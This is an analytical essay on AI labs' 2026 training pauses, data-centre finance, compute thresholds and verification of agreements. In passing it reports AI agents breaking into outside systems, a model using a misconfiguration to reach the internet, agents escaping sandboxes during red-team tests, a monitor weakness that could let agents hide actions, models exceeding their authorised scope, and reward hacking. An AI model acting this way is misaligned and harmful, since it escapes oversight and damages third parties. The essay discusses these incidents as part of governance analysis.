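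OpenAI's pauses followed a public incident in July, when its autonomous AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The policy required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By OpenAI's account, it kept this written commitment.

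On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold. The table lists the main stoppages, as the companies describe them.

| Company and period | What stopped | Length | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to production RL environments | About a month | Flawed environments returned after repair and review |
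| OpenAI, summer | RL training on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Resumed with stronger isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | The largest planned RL run | Not stated | Restarted under new safety and security requirements |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk RL environments and some cyber evaluations | Several weeks for the environments | Most had resumed by 31 August |
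| OpenAI, September | RL training and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Resumed on 1 October |

Both companies kept operating. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and product work. Anthropic kept its ordinary services running, although in the spring it had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and paused most new features.

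Some of OpenAI's changes should outlast the pauses. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it now alerts staff, who are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This makes small pauses routine, without anyone having to persuade the chief executive each time.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published four days later, confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and judged its safeguards good enough for release. One test gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI designed the tests and judged the results itself. It began releasing Astra on 3 September, less than a month after the first warning.

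The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI said it would stop all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models. To test its defences, it then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents succeeded by exploiting previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it found no easy route to the internet that agents could use while hiding from its monitors.

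OpenAI resumed frontier AI training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October. By then it was too late for outsiders to influence the decision, and they still had little information with which to judge it. The day before the announcement, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had published weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems from a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

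OpenAI also shelved the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported at the end of September, citing The Wall Street Journal. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised the original Astra for staying within its scope. The safety problem stopped the most capable version but not the whole product line. OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Terra, a smaller model in the series, by 28 October, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) recorded.

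### Pauses of weeks and leases of decades

The press reported OpenAI's 20-year lease in Pike County, Ohio, on 17 August, the day before OpenAI announced its first pause. The timing does not prove that OpenAI was hypocritical or that the pause was for show. OpenAI could stop training in the summer of 2026 without affecting the lease, because the Pike County site should not have any computers running until 2028, and a two-week pause lasts about 0.2 per cent as long as the lease.

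A short pause also costs little compared with the contracts. Astra's training used more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, leaving 100,000 chips idle for two weeks would cost about $100 million. OpenAI's contract with Oracle averages $60 billion a year, or $164 million a day. The idle chips probably cost OpenAI less than this estimate, since it could use some of them for other work, but the delay may well have cost it more than the idle chips did. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figures.

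Large contracts would make a long pause much harder to sustain than a short one. If a laboratory stopped training new models for a year, its customers would keep paying for the existing ones at first, but some would leave as rivals released better models. The laboratory would still owe rent, and lenders might refuse to finance its next site. Nobody has tried a pause that long during the boom, so the 2026 pauses don't show whether a heavily committed company could afford one. They do show that such large commitments don't make pausing impossible.

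The lease is some evidence of OpenAI's expectations. A company that thought it might have to pause training for years would be unlikely to lease this much capacity, unless it expected to use it to serve customers with its existing models. In its policy newsletter in those weeks, OpenAI wrote of the pause, "The point is not to stop progress." The same issue included an article on OpenAI's business being "at an inflection point".

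Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing means giving laboratories enough time to meet reasonable safety standards rather than imposing a fixed delay (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). By her standard, 11 days could be enough and six months could be too short. OpenAI's pause should therefore be judged by whether the company finished the checks it had set itself.

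### Calls for a common pace

A company that pauses alone gives its rivals time to catch up. In its August post, Anthropic therefore distinguished pacing within a company from pacing across the whole field. The first means putting safety before speed when they conflict, while the second needs coordination between companies and governments. Anthropic said the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for field-wide pacing as soon as possible. Legality matters because competitors that agree among themselves to slow down may break competition law.

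Laboratory employees had already asked the US government to act. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition. She guessed that this was 8 to 10 per cent of all employees at frontier laboratories. Some employees who did not sign may have agreed with the petition but not wanted to say so in public.

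On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's so they could check its safety practices. The industry would then coordinate its pace, and finally governments would cooperate internationally. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step whether or not anyone else did the same.

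Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, according to the news agency ANI. Three days after the essay, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. Meta's delay shows that a company can slow down without an agreement. But Zuckerberg's position relies on every company doing the same when it matters, and in the race models each company ignores most of the risk that its speed creates for others.

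On 29 September, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding". The accord turns Amodei's first step into an industry-wide pledge but doesn't set a common pace, which may be why Zuckerberg could sign it.

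Anthropic has begun the first step. On 15 October it announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic has no veto over what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to these without revealing the redacted material.

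These terms are better than some evaluators had feared. Reuters had reported that same week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August risk report, still needs approval to publish.

The newsletter writer Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued a month earlier that METR was too small, too close socially to the laboratories' staff, and powerless, because Anthropic could withdraw its access at any time. The publication terms partly address this, since METR can now embarrass Anthropic if it finds something wrong. But they don't let METR stop a training run, and Anthropic still chooses its own examiners. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators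 place inside large banks, though it admits that the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Bank examiners have the backing of a regulator with legal powers, which METR lacks.

OpenAI's progress is less clear. At the start of October it fired three safety researchers, including Wang, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and called the grounds pretexts, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). One of them, Mikita Balesni, feared OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to cut ties with METR. OpenAI said it remained committed to outside evaluators, and METR and Redwood published their pilot review two weeks later. That review is some evidence against Balesni's fear, though the work behind it predates the firings.

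Nobody appears to have taken the other two steps. No company has announced a way to coordinate its pace with its rivals, and the American and Chinese governments have not agreed on any limit. Evaluators could still help make an agreement possible by reporting on unreleased models, as Fudenberg and Koh suggested.

### Why the companies paused

Both companies cite safety concerns as their reason, and some of the evidence supports this. Anthropic froze its training environments in April, before this summer's incidents, but did not describe the freeze publicly until August, so it cannot have acted for immediate publicity. In February, it also discarded three days of training on a new model after noticing signs of reward hacking. But reward hacking also makes a model a worse product, so a company that cared only about its customers might have done the same.

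The companies' own security needs explain much of what they chose to stop. The summer and September pauses mainly affected work in which a model could run code, use tools or reach the internet. A model that can break out of its environment can also reach the company's secrets, and Anthropic considered its Mythos model valuable enough to attract well-resourced thieves. Even a company that didn't care about anyone else's safety would want to fix that weakness. Security needs explain OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra less well, because a model that is safe to keep in a laboratory may still be too dangerous to sell.

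The legal risk may have mattered too, since breaking into other people's computers is generally a crime and can lead to lawsuits. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Its lawyers presumably wanted it to stop the risky runs at once. But fear of liability does not explain Anthropic's April freeze, which came before the company knew of any break-in.

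In August The Business Times described OpenAI as heading for a public share offering. That prospect gives a company reason to avoid another scandal, but also to show fast growth and release its best model on time, so it could favor either pausing training or continuing it. Nothing published shows that it influenced a particular pause.

In 2026, these motives all favoured the same response. The dangerous behaviour threatened outsiders and the companies' own systems, legal position and reputation, and the remedies took only weeks. Good behaviour under those conditions is weak evidence of what a laboratory would do if a danger fell mainly on other people and the remedy took a year. For example, a model might help someone make a weapon when a rival was already selling an equally capable model. In its revised policy, Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case unless all the relevant competitors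 have strong protections.

### How spending pressure would show

There is no documented case of data centre costs making OpenAI or Anthropic weaken a safety decision. The broken compute promise of 2023 comes closest, but it concerned a shortage of chips, and the rewritten scaling policy concerned competitors. This lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because the relevant discussions take place in private.

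The most direct evidence that financial commitments influence safety decisions would be an internal message in which a manager cited rent, a lender or a revenue target as the reason to resume training or shorten a test. Contracts could also provide evidence. If a loan required OpenAI to reach a certain revenue by a certain date, or let lenders demand repayment after a delayed release, the contract would attach a financial cost to every pause. None of the published accounts of OpenAI's leases and financing describes such a clause, but the full contracts are not public.

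The conditions for restarting could also offer evidence of whether financial pressure influenced the decision to resume training. In August and September OpenAI set itself requirements to meet before it resumed. If investigators found that it had resumed a few days before a large financing closed, with some requirements unmet, that would be strong circumstantial evidence of financial pressure. If it had met them all, the restart would look like an ordinary engineering decision, even if the date was convenient. A record of the requirements and when the company met each one would do much to show which was the case. METR's staff at Anthropic could publish such a record after the next pause, if Anthropic does not redact it.

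A more ambitious test would compare companies. If spending pressure matters, laboratories with larger fixed payments should pause for less time after similar incidents, or release models with more known problems. OpenAI has contracted for very large amounts of computing capacity, yet it paused its most capable models twice and shelved a flagship, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. But OpenAI also had the most serious incident, and two companies are too few to establish a pattern.

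## Whether large data centres make AI easier or harder to govern

The argument that the spending boom makes AI easier to govern starts with how visible data centres are. METR needs Anthropic's permission to look inside the company, but anyone can look at a data centre from above. The buildings are large, give off a lot of heat and use a lot of electricity. The most advanced models also need chips from very few suppliers. Nvidia designs many of these chips and TSMC makes most of them, so a government with power over either company has power over much of the world's supply. The computers used for training are also much harder to move than a finished model, which a thief could carry away on a few disks.

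### Estimating compute from satellite images

Epoch AI finds data centres through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. When its researchers read that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched the county for recently cleared land and compared the buildings they found with an Amazon site in Indiana. According to Epoch AI, the combination of outdoor cooling units, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation distinguishes an AI data centre from a warehouse.

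The cooling units give a good clue to size, because nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat. Epoch AI estimates each unit's capacity from features such as the number and diameter of its fans, and then calculates

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

where the overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers with two fans each, which implies a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit gives the flow of cooling water, and that works out at about 212 MW.

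Permits and company statements can help check estimates of a data centre's power. Diesel generators pollute the air, so their owner normally needs a permit that shows their number and size. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six sources, with figures ranging from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building. It chose 147 MW, or about 1.2 GW for all eight buildings.

The method can produce large errors when analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin because it mistook one type of cooler for another. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, though each can hold tens of thousands of chips. Even when analysts identify the equipment correctly, product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be half or double the estimate. In the cases Epoch AI could check, its model's estimates were closer, at 77 to 118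 per cent of the reference value. Converting power to compute adds more uncertainty, because Epoch AI usually infers the type of chip from what the owner was buying a few months earlier.

Coverage is a larger problem than accuracy. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. Many sites under 100 MW are missing. Other researchers might also struggle to repeat the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images, and that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its own model to companies.

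None of this shows what the chips are running. A site looks much the same from above whether it is training a new model, running experiments or answering customers' questions. Cloud companies often keep their tenants secret, and even at Google's own site in Omaha, Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as a "speculative" user. Drones with thermal cameras can help show whether a building is operating. An outsider can therefore estimate a site's computing capacity, but a law on dangerous models depends on how that capacity was used.

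### What the thresholds require

Legislators have so far dealt with this by making developers count their own training compute.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission within two weeks; test the model, including with simulated attacks; assess and reduce serious risks; report serious incidents; secure the model and its physical infrastructure |
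| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days; developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ FLOP | Similar to California's for large developers, but with 72 hours to report an incident; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

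In the EU, crossing the threshold creates a presumption that a model poses "systemic risk", which the developer can try to rebut.

The United States briefly required companies to report the location and total computing power of any cluster able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 50,000 H100s at their peak 8-bit rate. The requirement came from an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A government with such a register would not need to estimate a data centre's capacity from its cooling fans.

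Suppose a developer has 500,000 H100-equivalents (Epoch AI's estimate for Abilene in April 2026), and each performs an effective 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Together they perform 2 × 10²⁰ operations a second, so they reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 14 hours and 10²⁶ FLOP in just under six days. The table applies the same rate to other amounts of compute.

| Compute | H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
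|---|---|---|---|
| Small cluster, about 2.6 MW of IT power | 3,200 | 90 days | 2.5 years |
| Medium cluster, about 26 MW | 32,000 | 9 days | 90 days |
| Abilene, April 2026 | 500,000 | 14 hours | 5.8 days |
| Abilene, November 2026 | 1.02 million | 7 hours | 2.8 days |
| All seven Stargate sites, if completed | 20 million | 21 minutes | 3.5 hours |

The assumed rate is about 20 per cent of an H100's 8-bit peak. Chips fall short of their peak because they wait for data and for each other, and because developers do some of the arithmetic at higher precision. The calculation also assumes that one training run has every chip to itself and never stops. The last row is the least realistic, since the seven sites are in five states and no developer would find it easy to train one model across all of them. (The power figures for the two clusters use Abilene's ratio of power to compute.)

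A fixed compute threshold will cover more models as spending grows. At $3 an hour for each H100-equivalent, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $21 million, which many companies can afford, and one of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $208 million. A developer whose largest model used a tenth of the threshold would cross it in about 17 months if its training compute grew fivefold a year, as that of the leading models has. Some of the newly covered models will be unremarkable by then, but regulators will still have to deal with them.

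The thresholds also cover models that can be trained at sites satellite analysts are likely to miss. In three months, a 26 MW cluster can train a model that California's law covers, and a cluster a tenth of that size can cross the European threshold.

### Capable models below the threshold

Developers keep learning to train equally good models with less compute. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses an estimate that better algorithms make a given amount of compute 2.8 times as effective each year. At that rate, in a little over two years a developer could match today's 10²⁶ FLOP model with 10²⁵ FLOP, which is far below the American thresholds. The estimate is based on language models up to 2023, and progress may have been faster or slower since.

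A developer can also give a model more compute each time it is used. This often improves the model's answers, and the thresholds count only training compute. Under one hypothesis that Gundlach and colleagues discuss, halving the training compute and doubling the compute for each use gives the same performance. A developer could then train at half the threshold and make up the difference whenever someone used the model. This would take a lot of data-centre capacity with millions of users, but a small group with one hard task might not mind paying for the extra compute. Running a model of a given quality has also become nine times cheaper each year, by the slowest estimate the researchers found.

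Open models are harder still to control through compute, because anyone can download them and run them on rented chips. The developer of a large open model may have legal duties, but it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about three months behind the best closed ones, compared with about a year in its 2024 estimate. The newer figure is over a year old and rests on test scores, which may overstate open models' abilities if their developers train with the tests in mind. But if the lag is near three months, inspecting the few largest data centres gains very little time before people who own no data centre have similar capabilities.

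The same threshold can therefore catch more and more ordinary models while it misses some capable ones. Legislators expected part of this. The European Commission can adjust its threshold or designate a model below it as a systemic risk, and California's technology department must recommend updates to the state's definitions each year. But somebody first has to notice that a model is dangerous by some means other than its training compute.

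### The governance window

Gundlach and colleagues argue that large developers will eventually lose most of their advantage, however much they spend. They measure a model's quality by its training loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next piece of text. With C as the compute used, adjusted for better algorithms, they take the loss to be

loss = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The first term shrinks as compute grows, but the loss never falls below 1.7. The researchers then compare two developers who both start with $1,000. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4 times a year and algorithms that improve 2.8 times a year. The leader also multiplies its budget by about 3.6 every year, while the "meek" developer never spends more than $1,000.

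With these numbers, the gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years, when the leader is spending 70 times as much as the other developer. After ten years the leader is spending over 300,000 times as much, but the gap has fallen to 0.09. It shrinks because both developers are approaching the same minimum loss, which the leader got close to earlier.

The researchers call the period when the gap is wide a "governance window". Only a few organisations have the strongest models during this period, so rules can target them, and they can work out safety procedures before the capability spreads widely. More spending by a careful developer could help by giving it longer with a powerful model before others catch up. Similarly, the race models imply that a developer with a wider lead can take more precautions. But the biggest spender may not be careful, and the researchers add that the window also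 lets a small group accumulate power.

The leader's advantage may already be shrinking. If the starting point is the budget of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, the advantage peaks in the early to middle 2020s. But under an older estimate of how loss falls with compute, the peak comes about ten years after the starting point.

However, the result assumes that developers train models to imitate a fixed body of human text. Laboratories now also use reinforcement learning, which can teach a model skills that are not in the text, and Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their conclusion holds there. They also accept that small differences may matter more where systems compete directly. In cybersecurity, being nearly equal would give a defender little protection if a slightly better attacker won nearly every time. Their data are also mixed. On one test, models that were cheap to run had moved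 much closer to the best, but among open models of different sizes the gap seemed to be constant or growing. A policy that depends on the window staying open until a particular year would therefore be risky.

### Grid connections and zoning

Governments already have considerable power over data centres, which need land, permits and usually a grid connection. On 3 August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres waiting to join the state's main grid. The grid operator, ERCOT, immediately stopped approving connections for data centres of 75 MW or more. On 21 September, Abbott halted environmental permits too. Regulators resumed the permits in mid-November, but National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted its pause on connections.

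A place in Texas's queue for grid connections is valuable enough that companies will answer questions to keep it. The first group of projects could get most of the grid's available power until 2032, and later ones may wait years for new transmission lines, according to E&E News' *Texas governor puts data center grid approvals on hold*. When the state's utility regulator asked 377 data-centre firms about water and power, only 28 replied, Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. Governor Abbott's later audit had more than 250 questions, and any project that withheld required information would lose its connection. Ninety-five per cent of projects responded to the audit.

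The public has learnt much less. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that ERCOT asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish their individual answers, and that only six had agreed by 3 December. ERCOT then offered to give each site's county instead of its coordinates.

The audit also helped separate real projects from speculative ones. Requests in the queue totalled 474 GW, more than five times the state's record demand. In September ERCOT provisionally placed 66 GW in its top tier and excluded 302 GW of projects from the first group. Officials had been able to learn little from connection requests about what anybody would build, as is also the case with investment pledges.

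But Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) lists the topics in Abbott's letter as financing, power, water, effects on neighbours, and ownership. Abbott did not ask what the computers would do. New York's governor had similar concerns in July, when she imposed a one-year moratorium on new data centres of 50 MW or more. That limit is sensible for protecting electricity bills, but it would be an odd one for AI safety, because a site just under it could still train a model of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months, on the assumptions used above.

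Such rules can apply to a single village, as in Lordstown, Ohio, where SoftBank has one of the seven Stargate sites. A developer called Bristolville 25 bought industrial land there in February 2025 and asked the village to review its plans in October. Two weeks later the village council banned data centres. According to the Marietta Times' *Village with data center moratorium won't have to consider site plan* (2026), the ban exempted data centres that already existed or were under construction, so it may not have affected SoftBank if work on its site had begun. The council later replaced the ban with a temporary moratorium, which it extended in June for another 180 days. In October 2026 the Ohio Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the village did not have to review Bristolville's plans.

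Lordstown officials say they do not want to keep data centres out permanently. The Vindicator's *Lordstown officials hail court decision on data centers* (2026) reports that they are writing zoning rules and may keep the moratorium into 2027 while they finish. Ohio has more than 100 such moratoriums, but in August OpenAI signed its lease in the state's Pike County for a campus about 30 times as large as the one planned for Lordstown.

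That lease does not show that a project moved from one place to the other. Evidence of relocation is still mostly prediction. In *New York becomes the first state to impose data center moratorium* (Reuters, 2026), the data centre operator Digital Realty said the state's moratorium would push investment elsewhere, but the company has an interest in that argument. The Texas pause was easier to avoid. Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) noted that the grid pause might not apply in about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region or to sites that generate all their own power. New Project Media's *Texas data center pause garners industry support, but brings out behind-the-meter bulls* reported that several energy companies expected the pause to increase demand for on-site generation. Abbott's second pause partly blocked that option, because gas plants need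 air permits, though some construction permits went through despite his order.

If a data centre project moves to another county or state, the world ends up with the same amount of compute, perhaps a few months later. If it moves to a country with weaker oversight, the compute becomes harder to govern. Pauses on data centre permits would slow AI development only if many places imposed them together, and even then developers could keep training models at existing sites.

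The standard grid contract that Texas regulators proposed in November would make large users disclose their water and energy use and would let officials audit them. These disclosures would be more useful for AI safety if a legislature added the number and type of chips and the names of the main tenants, which satellite analysts most often lack. Texas legislators will probably concentrate on costs. Some have proposed ending tax breaks for data centres and publishing the centres' agreements with local authorities, and the governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium.

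### Who loses from a slowdown

The argument that large data centres make AI harder to govern is mainly financial. A law that stopped OpenAI from training or selling its best models for a year could hurt the landlords, suppliers, lenders and local governments that depend on its data centres for income, including some with no other interest in AI.

AI companies and their investors spend heavily on politics. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million and supports candidates who favour light regulation. That November it chose its first target, Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

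Anthropic also depends on large data centres, so a company's compute commitments do not determine which side it takes. Leading the Future's best-known backers invest in AI companies or run them. They are not landlords or lenders, and might have opposed strict rules even if there were no long leases. Nobody has shown that lenders or building owners lobbied against an AI safety law to protect rental income. In Texas, large power companies such as Vistra and Constellation supported Abbott's audit because it would remove speculative projects from the queue. A company with a real project can gain from a rule that its weaker competitors fail to meet.

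Public guarantees would tie governments to the industry more directly. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a federal guarantee could make it cheaper to finance chips. She soon withdrew the remark, and Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. In October, however, OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers. Unlike a tax credit, which costs the government money once, a guarantee would cost it money whenever the borrower failed, so officials would have a reason to avoid any rule that cut the borrower's revenue. They could also demand inspections in return for the guarantee, but only before signing it.

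Voters may be a stronger counterweight than the lobbying argument implies. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, only one in three Americans approved of the fast pace of data-centre construction. Hinojosa campaigned against Abbott's record of welcoming data centres and beat him in November, although the election was also about many other issues. So far the public anger is about bills, water and noise. That anger might lead to support for AI safety rules, or a new governor might settle those complaints without regulating AI models.

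A few heavily invested companies are also easier to supervise than hundreds of small ones. Regulators know who they are, and the companies cannot move their data centres abroad. They also have much more to lose. California can fine a developer at most $1 million for a violation of SB 53. Jensen Huang estimates that a one-gigawatt site earns $40 billion a year, which is $1 million about every 13 minutes. Disconnecting the site would cost about $110 million a day. But a regulator may not dare to disconnect it if that would also cut off hospitals or banks that use the site and endanger the lenders. Smaller penalties, such as refusing to connect the next building, would be easier to carry out, but they work only while the company is still expanding.

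### What an international agreement could check

If the United States and China ever agreed to limit AI development, each would want to check that the other was complying. How much they could check today depends on what the agreement limited.

| Possible limit | What satellite images and permits could show | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| No new sites above 1 GW | Most violations, since construction takes a year or more | Sites close to the limit |
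| A cap on each country's total compute | A rough estimate | Small sites, the type of chip, chips rented abroad |
| A cap on the compute used to train any one model | The most a known site could have used | What it did use |
| A pause in training, with existing models still in service | Almost nothing | Whether the chips are training or serving customers |

Even the first limit would need a margin, because if Epoch AI's usual accuracy held, a site that looked like 1 GW would most likely be between 0.7 and 1.4 GW. Permits would also help less in a country that does not publish them. And a state could cheat without a huge site, because 32,000 H100-equivalents could train a 10²⁶ FLOP model in 90 days. To catch this, inspectors would have to track chips from the factory onwards. That is possible in principle because few factories make them, but it would be harder for the millions of chips that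 companies have already bought.

Inspectors would need evidence from inside the data centre to check the last two limits. Shavit (2023) proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are working on. The developer would hand over its account of the training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the run to see whether the records matched. They would then know how much compute the run had used without having to watch it continuously.

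*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six approaches to verification that could back each other up. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on monitoring devices that inspectors attach to them, and three on people, such as protected whistleblowers. The researchers conclude that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI this way, but many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them. A government would also worry that a rival's monitoring device could steal its models. The approaches that rely on people could start soonest, and METR's placement at Anthropic has provided some experience with them, though only at one company that agreed to it.

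Monitoring devices would be easier to install before a data centre opens than after it is full of customers' work. Six of the seven Stargate sites had no working computers as of the last report. Sites already running will also need new servers, about every six years if Alphabet's estimate is typical, so an agreement could phase in chips with the right security features as the old ones wear out.
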